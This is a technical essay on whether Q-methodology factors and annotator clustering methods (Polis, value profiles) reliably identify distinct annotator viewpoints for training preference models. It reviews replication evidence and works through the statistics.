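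*Impact of factor rotation on Q-methodology analysis* (Akhtar-Danesh, 2023) compared several rotations on two datasets. In one, the unrotated first factor and the matching varimax factor shared only three distinguishing statements. This probably overstates how much the choice of rotation matters in practice, because researchers seldom interpret unrotated factors.

Brown gives an example of seven people sorting statements about President Trump's priorities. Varimax rotation puts three military advisers on one factor and three domestic advisers on another, and the seventh person loads on both. If the seventh person is Trump himself, a researcher who knows this can instead rotate the factors so that Trump's sort defines the first one. All seven people then load on that factor, and the two groups of advisers fall at opposite ends of the second. The varimax solution would suggest training two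 reward models, while the researcher's rotation would suggest training one model for what everyone shares, with an adjustment for a single disagreement.

In *Rejoinder* (2016), Akhtar-Danesh accepts Brown's example because the researcher in it has a reason for the rotation before starting. He objects to turning the factors until something interpretable appears, which he compares to data dredging, and adds that many studies don't report how far they turned them. Braswell answers the charge of unreliability by saying that experienced researchers can repeat each other's rotations, but gives no data. Recording the angle would make a rotation repeatable, but wouldn't stop a researcher from choosing the angle because of what it shows. A developer can avoid both problems by committing to varimax before seeing the results, then reporting which annotators change factor under another reasonable rotation.

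### The standard error ignores how much people vary

As the earlier formulas show, the standard error of a statement's score depends on the number of flagged sorts, not on how much the people who made them disagree about the statement. *Identifying the Barriers to Human-Centered Design in the Workplace* reports standard errors of 0.277, 0.277, 0.333, 0.447 and 0.333 for its five factors. The formula gives these values for 3, 3, 2, 1 and 2 flagged sorts, so any other study with those numbers of flagged sorts would get the same standard errors.

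The assumed reliability of 0.8 is also the wrong correlation to use, because it describes two sorts by the same person, while a factor's ranking usually combines sorts by different people, which are likely to be less alike. For factor 3 of the Lipset data, the loadings imply an average correlation of about 0.44 between the three flagged sorts, after reversing FR9's. Using 0.44 instead of 0.8 in the formula raises the standard error from 0.28 to 0.55.

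Even with correct standard errors, some differences would appear by chance. Comparing three factors on 48 statements involves 144 tests, and about 7 of these would be significant at the 5% level if the viewpoints were identical.

Zabala and Pascual propose bootstrapping, which uses the variation in the data. They randomly draw a new set of participants from the original ones, allowing repeats, and rerun the whole analysis. Doing this 2,000 times gives a separate standard error for every statement and loading. The software must match the factors between runs because their order and signs can switch by chance.

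On the Lipset data, bootstrapping revealed problems that don't show up with the standard method. It flagged US8 for factor 2 in only 72% of the runs, even though US8's loading on that factor is 0.66, and it flagged FR9 for factor 3 in 59%. When Zabala and Pascual rebuilt the typical rankings from the averages across runs, 14 of the 33 statements moved by one column in factor 3, compared with 6 in factor 1 and 2 in factor 2. Their simulations suggest that bootstrapping is accurate with 45 or more participants, so the Lipset results, which come from nine, are only an illustration. The 60 annotators in the earlier design would be enough.

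### Factor sizes say nothing about prevalence

Because Q researchers pick participants for variety, the size of a factor can misrepresent how common its viewpoint is. Suppose 5% of the annotator pool in the earlier design holds a viewpoint. If two of the 45 participants drawn at random and five of the 15 chosen for their unusual labels hold it, they make up about 12% of the participants, more than twice the viewpoint's share of the pool.

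The random draw alone gives 2 out of 45, or 4%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 0.5% to 15%. To get a useful estimate, a developer has to classify the rest of the pool, for instance from their labels on the core pairs.

Defenders don't dispute any of this, but published results are easy to misread. The Zambian study reports that its first factor has 13 sorts and explains 42% of the variance, which a reader could take to mean that this factor is the main view in the district.

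### The dispute between Kampen and Tamás and Brown's group

Kampen and Tamás (2014), in *Overly ambitious*, reviewed the recommended practice of Q methodology and how researchers actually use it. They concluded that it doesn't provide the insight into human subjectivity that it promises, and that it doesn't deal adequately with threats to the more limited claims it could legitimately make. In a six-point reply, *Overly ambitious critics and the Medici Effect*, Brown, Danielson and van Exel (2014) said the critique was full of factual errors and compared the critics' resistance to understanding Q with the Medicis' attitude to Galileo.

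Brown and his co-authors argue that only the person doing the sorting has direct access to their own point of view. A Q-sort is therefore good evidence of what someone says they value, but it may not predict which answers they will choose. In PRISM, participants' stated priorities were only weakly related to their ratings. A developer can check whether people with similar sorts choose similar answers without settling the philosophical question of what subjectivity is.

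There is no complete list of opinions to sample from at random when choosing statements for the Q-set, so a researcher can't calculate how likely it is to have missed an opinion. Defenders of the method can reply that the Q-set only needs enough variety for people to express their views. This is reasonable for exploration, but it doesn't justify claiming to have found every viewpoint.

Critics can object that the researcher's expectations could influence the choice of factors and rotation in factor analysis. Defenders see that judgement as part of interpretation. If a choice changes who belongs to a cluster, the developer needs a reason for it that doesn't depend on liking the result.

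The defenders of the forced distribution have the better case, because the grid's shape has little effect and the developer can measure strength of feeling in other ways.

Ordinary factor analysis needs many more observations than variables. In Q, the statements are the observations and the people are the variables, so a study with 60 people and 48 statements has fewer observations than variables. Braswell notes that some standard extraction methods fail on such data, and gives this as a reason to use the centroid method or principal components. These methods work, but they don't remove the noise. The ratio of people to statements (n/N) still matters because it sets the size of the largest random eigenvalue, though no fixed minimum separates good studies from bad ones.

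Researcher bias can affect a Q study because a researcher writes the statements, picks the participants, chooses the number of factors and names the viewpoints. Other research involves similar choices, so this is no reason to reject Q in particular. But a developer may have commercial reasons to prefer viewpoints that are easy to serve. Having one team write the statements and another interpret the factors would reduce the risk of bias.

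Kampen and Tamás's overall verdict is too sweeping for the use considered here. A Q study can be useful for training without being a science of subjectivity, as long as its viewpoints predict people's labels. But defending Q by appealing to its philosophy doesn't make a noisy factor more reliable.

### Procedure or theory

A more recent exchange concerns whether following Q's steps without its theory counts as doing Q. Ramlo (2025), in *Beyond a set of procedures*, argues that describing Q by its procedures obscures its philosophical basis and its value for studying subjectivity scientifically. A commentary, *The importance of the theoretical basis of Q-methodology* (2025), agrees with her and stresses how much the theory mattered to Stephenson. The psychologist Paul Stenner also replied, and Ramlo answered him in *The importance of interdisciplinarity in research* (2025), emphasising that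 the methodology Stephenson created crossed disciplines.

The disagreement has a longer history. Stenner, in *Q Methodology as Qualiquantology*, had already responded to an attempt by Ramlo and Isadore Newman to place Q among "mixed methods", which combine qualitative and quantitative research. Wolf, in *Subjectivity, the Researcher, and the Researched*, observes that most Q studies look at perceptions, attitudes or discourses instead of subjectivity, so a study of what annotators want from an AI assistant would be a typical use of Q, even if it isn't what Stephenson intended.

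Ramlo (2016), in *Centroid and theoretical rotation*, says that Stephenson, on theoretical grounds, accepted only the centroid method and rotation by hand for the scientific study of subjectivity. Most Q researchers now use other methods, but they still debate the choice. The programme of the Q Conference (2026) lists a talk by Ramlo on tradition, innovation and technological change in Q, and another on AI and human subjectivity.

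A developer can learn from Stephenson without taking his side. His followers are right that a table of loadings doesn't explain what a viewpoint means, and that the participants are the best people to ask.

### Which objections matter for training

The most serious objections are that factors may be noise and that they aren't groups of people. If a developer splits annotators into five meaningless clusters and trains a reward model on each, each model gets a fifth of the labels. Its random errors become about √5, or 2.2, times larger, and nobody gets a model that suits them better.

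A missing viewpoint is almost as serious, because the Q results will look complete without it. The developer may still be able to detect it from the annotators' labels. If, based on the repeated items, stable differences between people could account for 40% of the disagreement, but the Q viewpoints account for only 10%, the developer should look for something the statements left out.

A developer who gives more widely held viewpoints more influence needs to know how common each viewpoint is in the population. If the developer weighted viewpoints by factor size instead, whose preferences count would depend on who was recruited.

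Rotation matters if training uses the flags to assign each annotator to one cluster. It matters much less if the reward model takes all of an annotator's loadings as inputs, because a linear layer can learn the same function from the loadings however the researcher rotates the axes. Using all the loadings also keeps annotators who are divided between factors.

The standard errors have little effect on a reward model trained only on labels. They matter more if the developer turns the distinguishing statements into written rules for an AI system that grades answers, because an unstable statement could become a rule that few of the people concerned support.

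The forced distribution matters least if the developer also has labels. Of two annotators with identical sorts, one might choose the blunter of two answers 90% of the time and the other 60%. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these rates to score gaps of 2.2 and 0.4, so the developer can use the labels to recover the difference in preference strength that was lost in the grid.

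## How well Q viewpoints have held up when studies are repeated

A developer who trains on viewpoints from a Q study needs to know whether a study with different annotators or statements would have found the same viewpoints. Kampen and Tamás and the defenders of Q methodology argued about its validity mostly on principle, and there is fairly little evidence from repeated studies. Researchers have often found similar viewpoints when repeating a study, but they have usually judged the similarity by reading the rankings. Factors defined by only a few people have been much less stable than those defined by many.

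### What published studies report

*A scoping review of Q-methodology in healthcare research* (Churruca, Ludlow and colleagues, 2021) examined 289 studies from 1966 to 2019. The median Q-set had 42 statements, and the median number of participants was 33 for patients and carers and 39 for health workers. Studies found between 0 and 21 factors in total across their participant groups, most commonly four (100 studies, or 35%). The factors explained 53.4% of the variance on average (range 20% to 91%), but 31.1% of the studies didn't report this figure.

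The average of 53.4% is higher than chance would produce, which suggests that the average study found real structure. If 36 people sorted 42 statements at random, random matrix theory predicts that the four largest factors would still explain about 32% of the variance. But the total doesn't show how many of a study's factors are real. If everyone broadly shared one ranking, so that any two sorts correlated at 0.35, and the other three factors were pure noise, the four factors together would explain about 54%.

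Many studies also left out how the researchers reached their factors, with the extraction method missing or unclear in 30.1% of them and the rotation method in 25.3%. Readers can't rerun these analyses, and if a later study finds different viewpoints, they can't tell whether the people differed or only the method. Thirty-three studies reused a Q-set from earlier research, which would have allowed a direct comparison of factors, but Churruca and colleagues didn't record whether the factors matched or formally assess the studies' quality. Their checklist for future authors includes the variance explained and the reasons for choosing the number of factors, but no test of stability.

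Only two of the 289 studies built a survey from their viewpoints to measure how common each one was in a larger group, which a Q study alone can't show.

The problem probably extends beyond healthcare. In *Methodological choices in applications of Q methodology*, a review of work from all disciplines between 2015 and 2019, Dieteren and colleagues (2023) identified 965 articles and observed that researchers have varied more in how they apply the method as it has become more popular. Researchers may also be less likely to publish studies that find no clear factors, which would make Q look more dependable in the published record than it is.

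### New people and new statements

The most demanding test of a Q viewpoint is to repeat the study with different people and different statements. *The Issue of Generalization in Q Methodology* (Thomas and Baas, 1992) reports two such tests, on opinions of two American presidents.

In the first Reagan study, 75 people sorted 56 statements, and the researchers interpreted two viewpoints, one hostile and one admiring. Those statements were all favourable or unfavourable, which might have kept a third view from appearing, so the second study's 60 statements also included mixed and neutral ones. When 47 other people sorted them, the researchers again found only two viewpoints, one hostile and one admiring.

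The same theory of Reagan's appeal had shaped both Q-sets and both rotations, so the two researchers studied George H. W. Bush separately. Each collected statements without knowing what the other was doing, and both used varimax rotation. One study had 47 participants and 60 statements, and the other had 40 and 50. Both produced three factors. The first separated Bush's admirers from his opponents, the second represented people who doubted his sincerity, and the third represented people who praised him as a statesman.

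Thomas and Baas judged these matches by reading the rankings, and argued that no simple statistic could measure them. But both studies in each pair include a statement with almost the same wording, which allows a small check. The table gives the statement's column in each factor's ranking, from −5 to +5.

| Statement, in brief | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Reagan: hard-working people who didn't want handouts made America | −3, +3 | −4, +3 |
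| Bush: capable in foreign policy, disengaged at home | +1, −1, −4 | −2, +5, +1 |

The Reagan statement stayed within one column on both factors. The Bush statement moved three columns on the first factor, six on the second and five on the third. One statement isn't enough to refute a match between whole rankings, and its position depends partly on the statements around it. Still, the two "sincerity" factors may be less alike than their descriptions suggest. If both Q-sets had included the same 15 or 20 statements, the researchers could have calculated a correlation.

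Fairweather (1981), in *Reliability and Validity of Q-Method Results*, repeated Lewis's study of private forest owners in Missouri. He recruited different owners one to two years later and reworded 17 of the 60 statements. Both studies found three types of owner. Each of four aims for the land had 15 statements, so adding up the columns where an aim's statements were placed shows how much each type cared about that aim.

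| Type | Study | Timber | Wildlife and recreation | Grazing | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lewis | 12 | 15 | −9 | 30 |
| 1 | Fairweather | 21 | 19 | −15 | 37 |
| 2 | Lewis | 13 | 15 | 15 | 17 |
| 2 | Fairweather | 32 | 20 | 19 | 7 |
| 3 | Lewis | 24 | 13 | −3 | 11 |
| 3 | Fairweather | 40 | 14 | −15 | 22 |

Types 1 and 3 match well, but type 2 doesn't. In Lewis's study, type 2 landowners valued the four aims almost equally, with preservation slightly ahead. In Fairweather's, they put timber far ahead and preservation last. Fairweather considered this a minor difference and concluded that all three types had reappeared. That may be fair for a general description of landowners, but a developer who trained models on the two versions of type 2 would teach the models different priorities.

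### Dividing one sample into groups

An easier test is to split the participants of one study and analyse each part separately. Brouwer (1992), in *Validity*, had 54 Dutch people sort 80 statements about political ideology, then divided them into three groups of 18. For each of four sets of 20 statements, he compared the statements' scores on each group's first factor. The 12 correlations ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 and averaged 0.85.

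These figures are less impressive than they look, because Brouwer compared only the first factor before rotation, which often reflects what most participants have in common. In his three groups it explained between 22% and 28% of the variance. If it reflected one shared ranking, two people's sorts would have had an average correlation of about 0.2. The average rankings of two separate groups of 18 would then correlate at

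18 × 0.2 / (1 + 17 × 0.2) = 0.82

even if the population contained no distinct viewpoints at all. Brouwer's result is therefore good evidence of a stable average, which a pooled reward model already captures, and weak evidence of stable viewpoints.

Each interviewer had also contributed one person to each group, and Brouwer acknowledged that an interviewer's habits or the local area could therefore have made the groups more alike. One interviewer's three sorts were suspiciously similar, but leaving them out barely changed the correlations.

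Brouwer also found, more worryingly for a developer who wants to assign people to clusters, that people's scores on one set of 20 statements barely predicted their scores on another. The scores came from an ordinary factor analysis of each set, and correlations between sets ranged from −0.44 to 0.57, with most within 0.3 of zero. The two stacks of statements he used were not equivalent, and he suspected that the sorting format put ordinary factor analysis at a disadvantage. But the comparison shows that people's positions can change with the set of statements used, even when the statements' positions are stable across groups of people.

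### Adding participants to a study

Fairweather (2001), in *Factor Stability, Number of Significant Loadings, and Interpretation*, examined how viewpoints change as a study grows. He took three New Zealand studies, in which between 66 and 111 people had sorted photographs of landscapes, and generally repeated the analysis after every ten people. He then compared each provisional factor with its final version. This is what happened to a factor he called "Pure Nature", from a study with 26 photographs:

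| People analysed | People defining the factor | Correlation with the final ranking | Photographs more than one column from their final place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.73 | 9 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.82 | 7 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.91 | 2 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.85 | 5 |
| 50 | 12 | 0.88 | 4 |
| 60 | 22 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 111 | 32 | 1.00 | 0 |

Adding participants didn't steadily improve the factor. When the sample grew from 30 to 40, the number of participants defining the factor fell from 10 to 4, and its ranking moved further from the final ranking.

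The simplest of the three studies had two sorting tasks with two main factors each, and the interpretations of three of those four factors barely changed after the first ten people. The other two studies had three and five factors, and their early interpretations often changed. On a factor about family holidays, a photograph of Lake Tarawera went from neutral to strongly liked, then to strongly disliked, and back to neutral. After 40 people, 12 of the 30 photographs were still more than one column from their final place.

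Fairweather tentatively suggests six to eight defining people per factor for moderate stability and about 12 for high stability, compared with the usual rule of two or three. About 70% of his participants clearly represented a factor, so a study with five factors would need at least 47 to 57 people for moderate stability and 86 for high stability. These totals assume that the defining people are spread evenly over the factors, which is unlikely.

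Fairweather's test was also easy to pass, because every provisional sample was part of the final one. The correlation had to reach 1.00 by the end, whether or not the viewpoint would have appeared in a new sample. A correlation above 0.8 is also not enough to identify a factor. In the "Pure Nature" study, provisional factors with three defining people correlated at 0.82 to 0.85 with their own final versions, but two final factors that Fairweather treated as different viewpoints correlated at 0.85 with each other. To count as a match, two factors should therefore correlate clearly more strongly than similar but distinct viewpoints do.

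### Resampling the Lipset data

Zabala and Pascual's bootstrap also shows how much factors can depend on particular people. US8 kept its original factor in 72% of the resamples and FR9 in 59%, while the other seven Lipset participants kept theirs in 83% to 98%. When US8 moved, it usually moved to factor 3 (22% of resamples), while FR9 moved to factors 1 and 2 equally often (11% each).

Some of this instability was inevitable with so few participants. Three people define each Lipset factor, and a resample of nine draws includes at most one of those three about 26% of the time. The viewpoint is then represented by one person's ranking or by none. Factor 3, the weakest, was the least stable. Five of the statements that originally distinguished it from the other factors changed column, compared with one each for factors 1 and 2.

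A bootstrap can't replace a new study because it reuses the same people and statements, so it can't reveal a viewpoint that the original study missed. Zabala and Pascual also extracted three factors every time and matched them to the original three, so their procedure tested the details of those factors but not whether three was the right number.

### The same people, sorting again

People who repeat a Q-sort usually produce a similar ranking. Fairweather's 1981 paper cites a study in which people sorted again after one and two weeks, with correlations above 0.95. It also cites the case of one person who sorted 90 statements again after eleven months, with a correlation of 0.81. *A longitudinal Q-study to assess changes in students' perceptions* (Akhtar-Danesh, Brewer-Deluce and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies that report correlations of at least 0.80. The conventional figure of 0.8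 for a person's agreement with their own earlier sort therefore seems reasonable, at least over short periods.

But someone can rank the statements similarly both times and still switch viewpoints. Fairweather had seven of the original Missouri landowners sort the revised statements, and only five still had their highest loading on the same factor. One of the two who switched originally had the strongest loading of the seven, at 0.83. Fairweather had chosen these seven because they represented their factors well, so they should have been less likely to switch than most participants. With seven people, the true share who would stay could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%.

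Over longer periods, unreliable measurement is hard to separate from real changes of opinion. A 1967 study of attitudes to the Vietnam War found one "hawk" and three "dove" viewpoints. A similar study a year later found only two of the dove viewpoints. According to Fairweather, the researcher assumed that public opinion had changed, but the design couldn't rule out that the third dove viewpoint was a product of the first sample.

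Akhtar-Danesh and colleagues had the same 31 students sort 44 statements about an online anatomy course in two successive semesters, so they could follow individuals. The first sorts produced three factors, defined by 12, 12 and 5 students. By the second semester, the first group had changed significantly on six of its 12 distinguishing statements and the second group on three of its seven. The third group, who preferred learning in person, hadn't changed significantly on any of its eight.

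The researchers concluded that some students had adjusted to online learning, which is plausible. Students who had strongly agreed that they needed more time in exams were neutral by the second semester. But the researchers chose the distinguishing statements for their unusual scores in the first sort, and such scores tend to move back towards the middle when measured again, even if nobody changes their mind. Five students are also too few to detect small changes, so the third group may not have been as steady as it appears. The researchers also compared the original groups' scores over time but did not test whether a new analysis of the second sorts would produce the same three groups.

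Some viewpoints may last longer than others. Zabala and Pascual cite a repeated Q study of farmers' environmental views that reached this conclusion. A developer who plans to use the same clusters for several years would need to recheck them periodically.

### The closest use in AI research

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, used Q methodology to compare the moral priorities of people and language models. They had 35 people in 22 countries sort 140 moral statements into nine columns. Principal components analysis with varimax rotation gave three factors, which the researchers named Empathic Protection (defined by 22 people), Civic Decency (8), and Liberty & Accountability (5).

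Those numbers add up to all 35 participants. In Fairweather's studies, about 30% of people did not clearly represent any single factor. Zheng and colleagues probably assigned each person to the factor on which they loaded highest, so some of the defining sorts may come from people who were divided between viewpoints.

The choice of statements may also have influenced the result. The researchers started from a theory with 19 basic values, but 42 of their 140 statements express just one of these, concern for the welfare of all people. No statement mainly expresses humility, the search for novelty or control of wealth. A viewpoint centred on any of those three would have had little chance to appear, while people who cared about others' welfare had many statements to agree on.

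To test stability, the researchers repeated the analysis, leaving out one participant at a time, and compared the new typical rankings with the original ones. The average rank correlations were 0.997, 0.981 and 0.950. They reasonably take this as evidence that no single participant drives the three factors. This is much weaker evidence that another 35 people would produce the same factors, because the samples being compared share almost all their participants.

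Suppose n people define a factor, their sorts have an average correlation of r with each other, and each counts equally. If one of them leaves and the others stay in the group, the old and new typical rankings correlate at

√(V_n / V_(n−1)), where V_n = (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With n new people who hold the same viewpoint, the expected correlation is instead

nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The table applies both formulas to factors of the sizes that Zheng and colleagues found.

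| People defining the factor | One person left out, r = 0 | New people, r = 0 | One person left out, r = 0.3 | New people, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.98 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

Even when the people in the group have nothing in common (r = 0), leaving one of them out gives a correlation of at least 0.89. The average over all 35 participants would be higher, because 30 of the 35 omissions wouldn't remove anyone from the smallest group. With five unrelated sorts, that average would be 0.98 if nobody changed groups. The reported 0.950 is lower, probably because leaving someone out also changed the rotation or moved other people between factors.

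The third factor could still reflect a real viewpoint. Zheng and colleagues used parallel analysis to help choose the number of factors, and their long list of statements makes small groups easier to detect. With 35 people and 140 statements, five people who agreed only with each other would stand out from random data if their sorts had an average correlation above about 0.13. But finding out whether anyone beyond these five holds the viewpoint would require a new sample.

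The researchers also had 12 language models rank the same statements 20 times each. The structure of the models' rankings had little in common with that of the human rankings (rank correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.18), and two models gave the same ranking every time, which left no variation to compare. Rewording the prompt for GPT-5.1 changed its average ranking so much that the versions correlated at only 0.10 in one setting and 0.30 in another, so model-generated sorts are a poor substitute for annotators' own.

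### Repeating a study with annotators

No published study appears to have run Q methodology on preference annotators and then trained a model on the viewpoints it found. Zheng and colleagues did not train a model on their factors, and they leave for future work whether differences in moral priorities predict differences in behaviour. A developer who trains on Q viewpoints would therefore be relying on a series of steps that nobody has tested together.

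The developer can at least test whether the viewpoints reappear by repeating the study with a second group of annotators. In the earlier design, 60 of the 200 annotators sort 48 statements. The developer could first split the pool at random into two halves of 100, then select 60 people from each half in the same way as before. Paying the second group would add only about £400 at the rate used earlier. If the developer instead chose the first group from the whole pool, it would include most of the annotators with unusual labels, and the second study would be less likely to find the same minority views.

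The developer then analyses the halves separately, using the same extraction and rotation, and correlates every typical ranking from one half with every typical ranking from the other. In the invented results for that design, 19 people defined viewpoint A, 15 defined B and 5 defined C. If the sorts of people who share a viewpoint correlate at 0.4, the expected correlation between the halves is 0.93 for A, 0.91 for B and 0.77 for C. A correlation of 0.77 could be a match, but only if C resembles its counterpart much more than it resembles the other viewpoints. If 12 people defined C, its expected correlation would rise to 0.89, so recruiting more people who might share that viewpoint would make the test much clearer.

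The second half could also sort a Q-set in which a quarter of the statements are reworded. The 36 unchanged statements would be enough to correlate the rankings, and the reworded ones would show whether a viewpoint depends on particular phrases. But if a viewpoint failed to reappear, the developer wouldn't know whether the new people or the new wording was the cause, so it is safer to reword statements only after an exact repeat has succeeded.

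Finally, a randomly chosen group of annotators should sort the original statements again a few weeks later, to show how often people keep the same viewpoint. The group should include people who were divided between factors, unlike Fairweather's retest, which used only the clearest examples of each viewpoint. If 80% of people would keep their viewpoint, retesting 20 people gives a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and retesting 60 gives about 10.

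## Finding clusters in preference labels already collected

Few developers have Q-sorts from their annotators, but many have preference labels. If the labels carry annotator identifiers, a developer can look for viewpoints in them without collecting more data. One method groups people by how they voted on the same items, another groups them by written descriptions of their values, and a third measures how much each person cares about particular features of an answer. All three can find differences between people, but many of those found so far are in how strict people are or how they like answers laid out.

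### Grouping people by their votes

Polis is an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. It then groups the voters, roughly as follows:

1. Make a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Enter 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass.
2. Fill the gaps where people didn't vote, for instance with the statement's average.
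3. Use principal components analysis to find the two weighted sums of the columns that vary most between people. Each person's two totals become their position on a map.
4. Run k-means clustering, which places k centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats until nobody changes group.
5. For each group, list the statements on which its votes differ most from everyone else's.

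The same calculation works for preference labels if the columns are pairs of answers and the entries record which answer each person chose. In the earlier project, where 200 annotators all judge 100 core pairs, the table would have no gaps.

Like Q methodology, this method looks for the main directions in which people differ. But k-means puts everyone in a group, including people halfway between two centres. Votes also reflect how readily each person agrees in general, a difference the Q grid removes. People who agree with nearly everything may end up in a group together without sharing any particular priority. Comparing how often each group agrees overall can help detect this. Choices between two answers avoid the problem because nobody can choose both.

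Researchers at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, used Polis to find opinion groups before training a model (Huang, Liao et al., 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). They recruited 1,002 American adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, and asked them for rules that an AI chatbot should follow. Participants contributed 1,127 statements, and the researchers kept 275 after removing duplicates and unsuitable entries. Participants cast 38,252 votes, which is about 38 each, although the paper gives an average of 34.

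Even if every vote was on one of the 275 remaining statements, the table was at most 14% full. Two people who each voted on a random 38 statements would have about five in common. That overlap may be enough for a rough map of a thousand people, but not to place each of them reliably.

Polis found two groups. The paper gives their sizes as 708 and 386, which add up to more than the 1,002 participants, so the exact sizes are uncertain. Huang and colleagues used the groups to choose principles that both would accept. They scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, which is the probability that a member of one group agrees with it multiplied by the same probability for the other group. Suppose one group has two-thirds of the participants, and 95% of that group agrees with a statement but only 40% of the other group does. Then 77% of all participants agree, but the score is only 0.95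 × 0.40 = 0.38.

The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85% of each of the two groups agrees with it. They chose this cut-off so that the public's list would contain as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own list, which had 95. They then merged similar statements, which left 75 principles (Anthropic, 2023).

The researchers then trained a single model on the list using Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI system compares answers according to written principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". The model did about as well on language and maths tests as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and showed less social bias in all nine categories tested. But these results don't show whether finding the groups helped, because the researchers didn't train a comparison model on principles chosen by a simple majority.

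A statement needed at least 72% support in each group, so the larger group couldn't impose a principle on the smaller one. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is therefore only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles that most participants choose would govern. The 72% requirement protects a minority only if it makes up a large part of some group. Suppose 5% of participants reject a statement and everyone else accepts it. If the objectors all belong to a group with a third of the participants, they make up only 15% of that group, so the statement scores 0.85 and passes.

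The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 85% support in every group scores 0.72 with two groups but 0.52 with four, so a developer who finds more groups needs a lower cut-off.

Most of the statements weren't very divisive. Huang and colleagues measured polarization as 1 minus the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed, and the median was 0.25, which would be a split of about 88 to 12 if nobody had passed. Some of this consensus may come from general wording. People can agree that an AI should be respectful while disagreeing about what respect requires, as PRISM's participants did about truthfulness.

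### Grouping people by descriptions of their values

Grouping people by their votes works badly when annotators have few items in common. Sorensen and colleagues avoid this problem by using their value profiles, the descriptions that a language model writes from each person's ratings. Their clustering method searches for the few profiles that best predict everyone's labels:

1. Pick 100 of the annotators' profiles at random as candidates.
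2. For every item and every candidate, record the probability that the model trained to predict labels from profiles gives to each possible label.
3. For each annotator and each candidate, add up −ln(probability) over the labels the annotator actually gave. A lower total means a better fit.
4. Start with as many profiles as there should be clusters, and assign each annotator to the one that fits best. Replace one profile at a time with whichever candidate lowers the overall total most, until no replacement helps.
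5. Assign new annotators to clusters using some of their labels, and test how well the clusters predict the rest.

Suppose an annotator gave three labels, and one profile gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The negative natural logs of these probabilities add up to 0.69. Another profile gives the same labels probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, for a total of 2.12. The annotator joins the first profile's cluster because its total is lower.

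This search can easily miss a small group. If 1% of a large pool hold a viewpoint, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 candidate profiles came from that group. Even if one did, the search might not choose it first, because it picks whatever lowers the total most. Giving 5% of annotators their own profile might improve predictions of their labels by 0.3 per label, which is 0.015 averaged over everyone. Splitting the other 95% into strict and lenient groups might improve predictions for them by only 0.05 per label, but that averages 0.048, so the search would make that split first. Sorensen and colleagues suggest looking for people whose labels no profile predicts well. They may hold an unusual view or be labelling carelessly, and their labels on repeated items can help tell which.

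To measure how well the clusters work, Sorensen and colleagues calculate how much the average −ln(probability) of held-out labels falls when they give the model information about the annotator. They call this fall usable information. On DICES, it was 0.105 when they gave the model up to 16 of the annotator's own labels, and 0.064, about 60% as much, when they gave it only the annotator's cluster (one of two).

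The table gives the results for all six datasets. A negative percentage means that predictions using the clusters were worse than predictions made with no information about the person.

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Ratings | Usable information from own labels | Kept by 2 clusters | 4 clusters | 8 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Toxicity of chatbot conversations | 160 | 65,000 | 0.105 | 60% | 88% | 93% |
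| OpinionQA | American survey questions | 10,000 | 731,000 | 0.158 | 56% | 69% | 77% |
| Hate speech | Online comments | 864 | 37,000 | 0.079 | −5% | 37% | 46% |
| ValuePrism | Morality of actions | 4,500 | 199,000 | 0.305 | 0% | 20% | 23% |
| Habermas | British political questions | 259 | 3,100 | 0.042 | −4% | −19% | −14% |
| PRISM | Chatbot replies | 1,400 | 8,000 | 0.009 | 131% | 114% | 5% |

The paper's text reports that two clusters kept 51% on OpinionQA, but its detailed results give 56%, which matches the reported losses. The text also reports that clustering kept at least 20% on the hate speech and ValuePrism data, but this took four or eight clusters, and two clusters kept nothing on either dataset.

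The gains in accuracy were modest. On DICES, accuracy rose from 71.8% with no information about the rater to 75.6% with two clusters and 76.9% with eight. On OpinionQA, it rose from 52.0% to 59.3% with two clusters and 60.8% with eight.

A smooth range of strictness among raters could explain the DICES results as well as separate camps could, although Sorensen and colleagues suggest that most raters in DICES and OpinionQA may fall into a few "modes" of agreement. If people differed only in how strict they are, along a single bell-shaped curve, cutting the curve in the middle would give two groups whose averages are 0.8 standard deviations from the centre. Knowing which group someone is in would account for 0.8², or 64%, of the variance. The best divisions into four and eight groups would account for 88% and 97%. The corresponding DICES figures are 60%, 88% and 93%, but they measure usable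 information rather than variance, so the close match is partly luck.

The profiles also suggest that the clusters differ in strictness. One of the two DICES profiles describes a rater who tolerates offensive language and defines toxicity narrowly, and the other describes a rater who reacts strongly to overt negativity and is sensitive to potential harm. But both also describe the rater as caring more about intent than impact, so a developer shouldn't assume that every line of a profile describes a difference between the clusters. The prompt invited the language model to speculate about people's values. One profile in the eight-cluster version mentions a focus on the last turn of the conversation, which may reflect how someone understood the task.

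Profile quality depends heavily on the model that writes the profiles. On DICES, profiles by Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro kept 71% of the usable information, but profiles by two smaller models made predictions worse than having no profile. Four clusters did better than giving each person their own Gemini profile, probably because the search assigns each person the profile that best predicts their labels, even if it was written about someone else.

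On the hate speech data, the clusters differed in more specific ways, such as tolerance of profanity and discomfort with stereotyping. Two raters in that dataset seldom judged the same comment, so this result is encouraging for developers with sparse data. The weak result on ValuePrism isn't evidence about how people group, because each of its "raters" is a written value, right or duty rather than a person.

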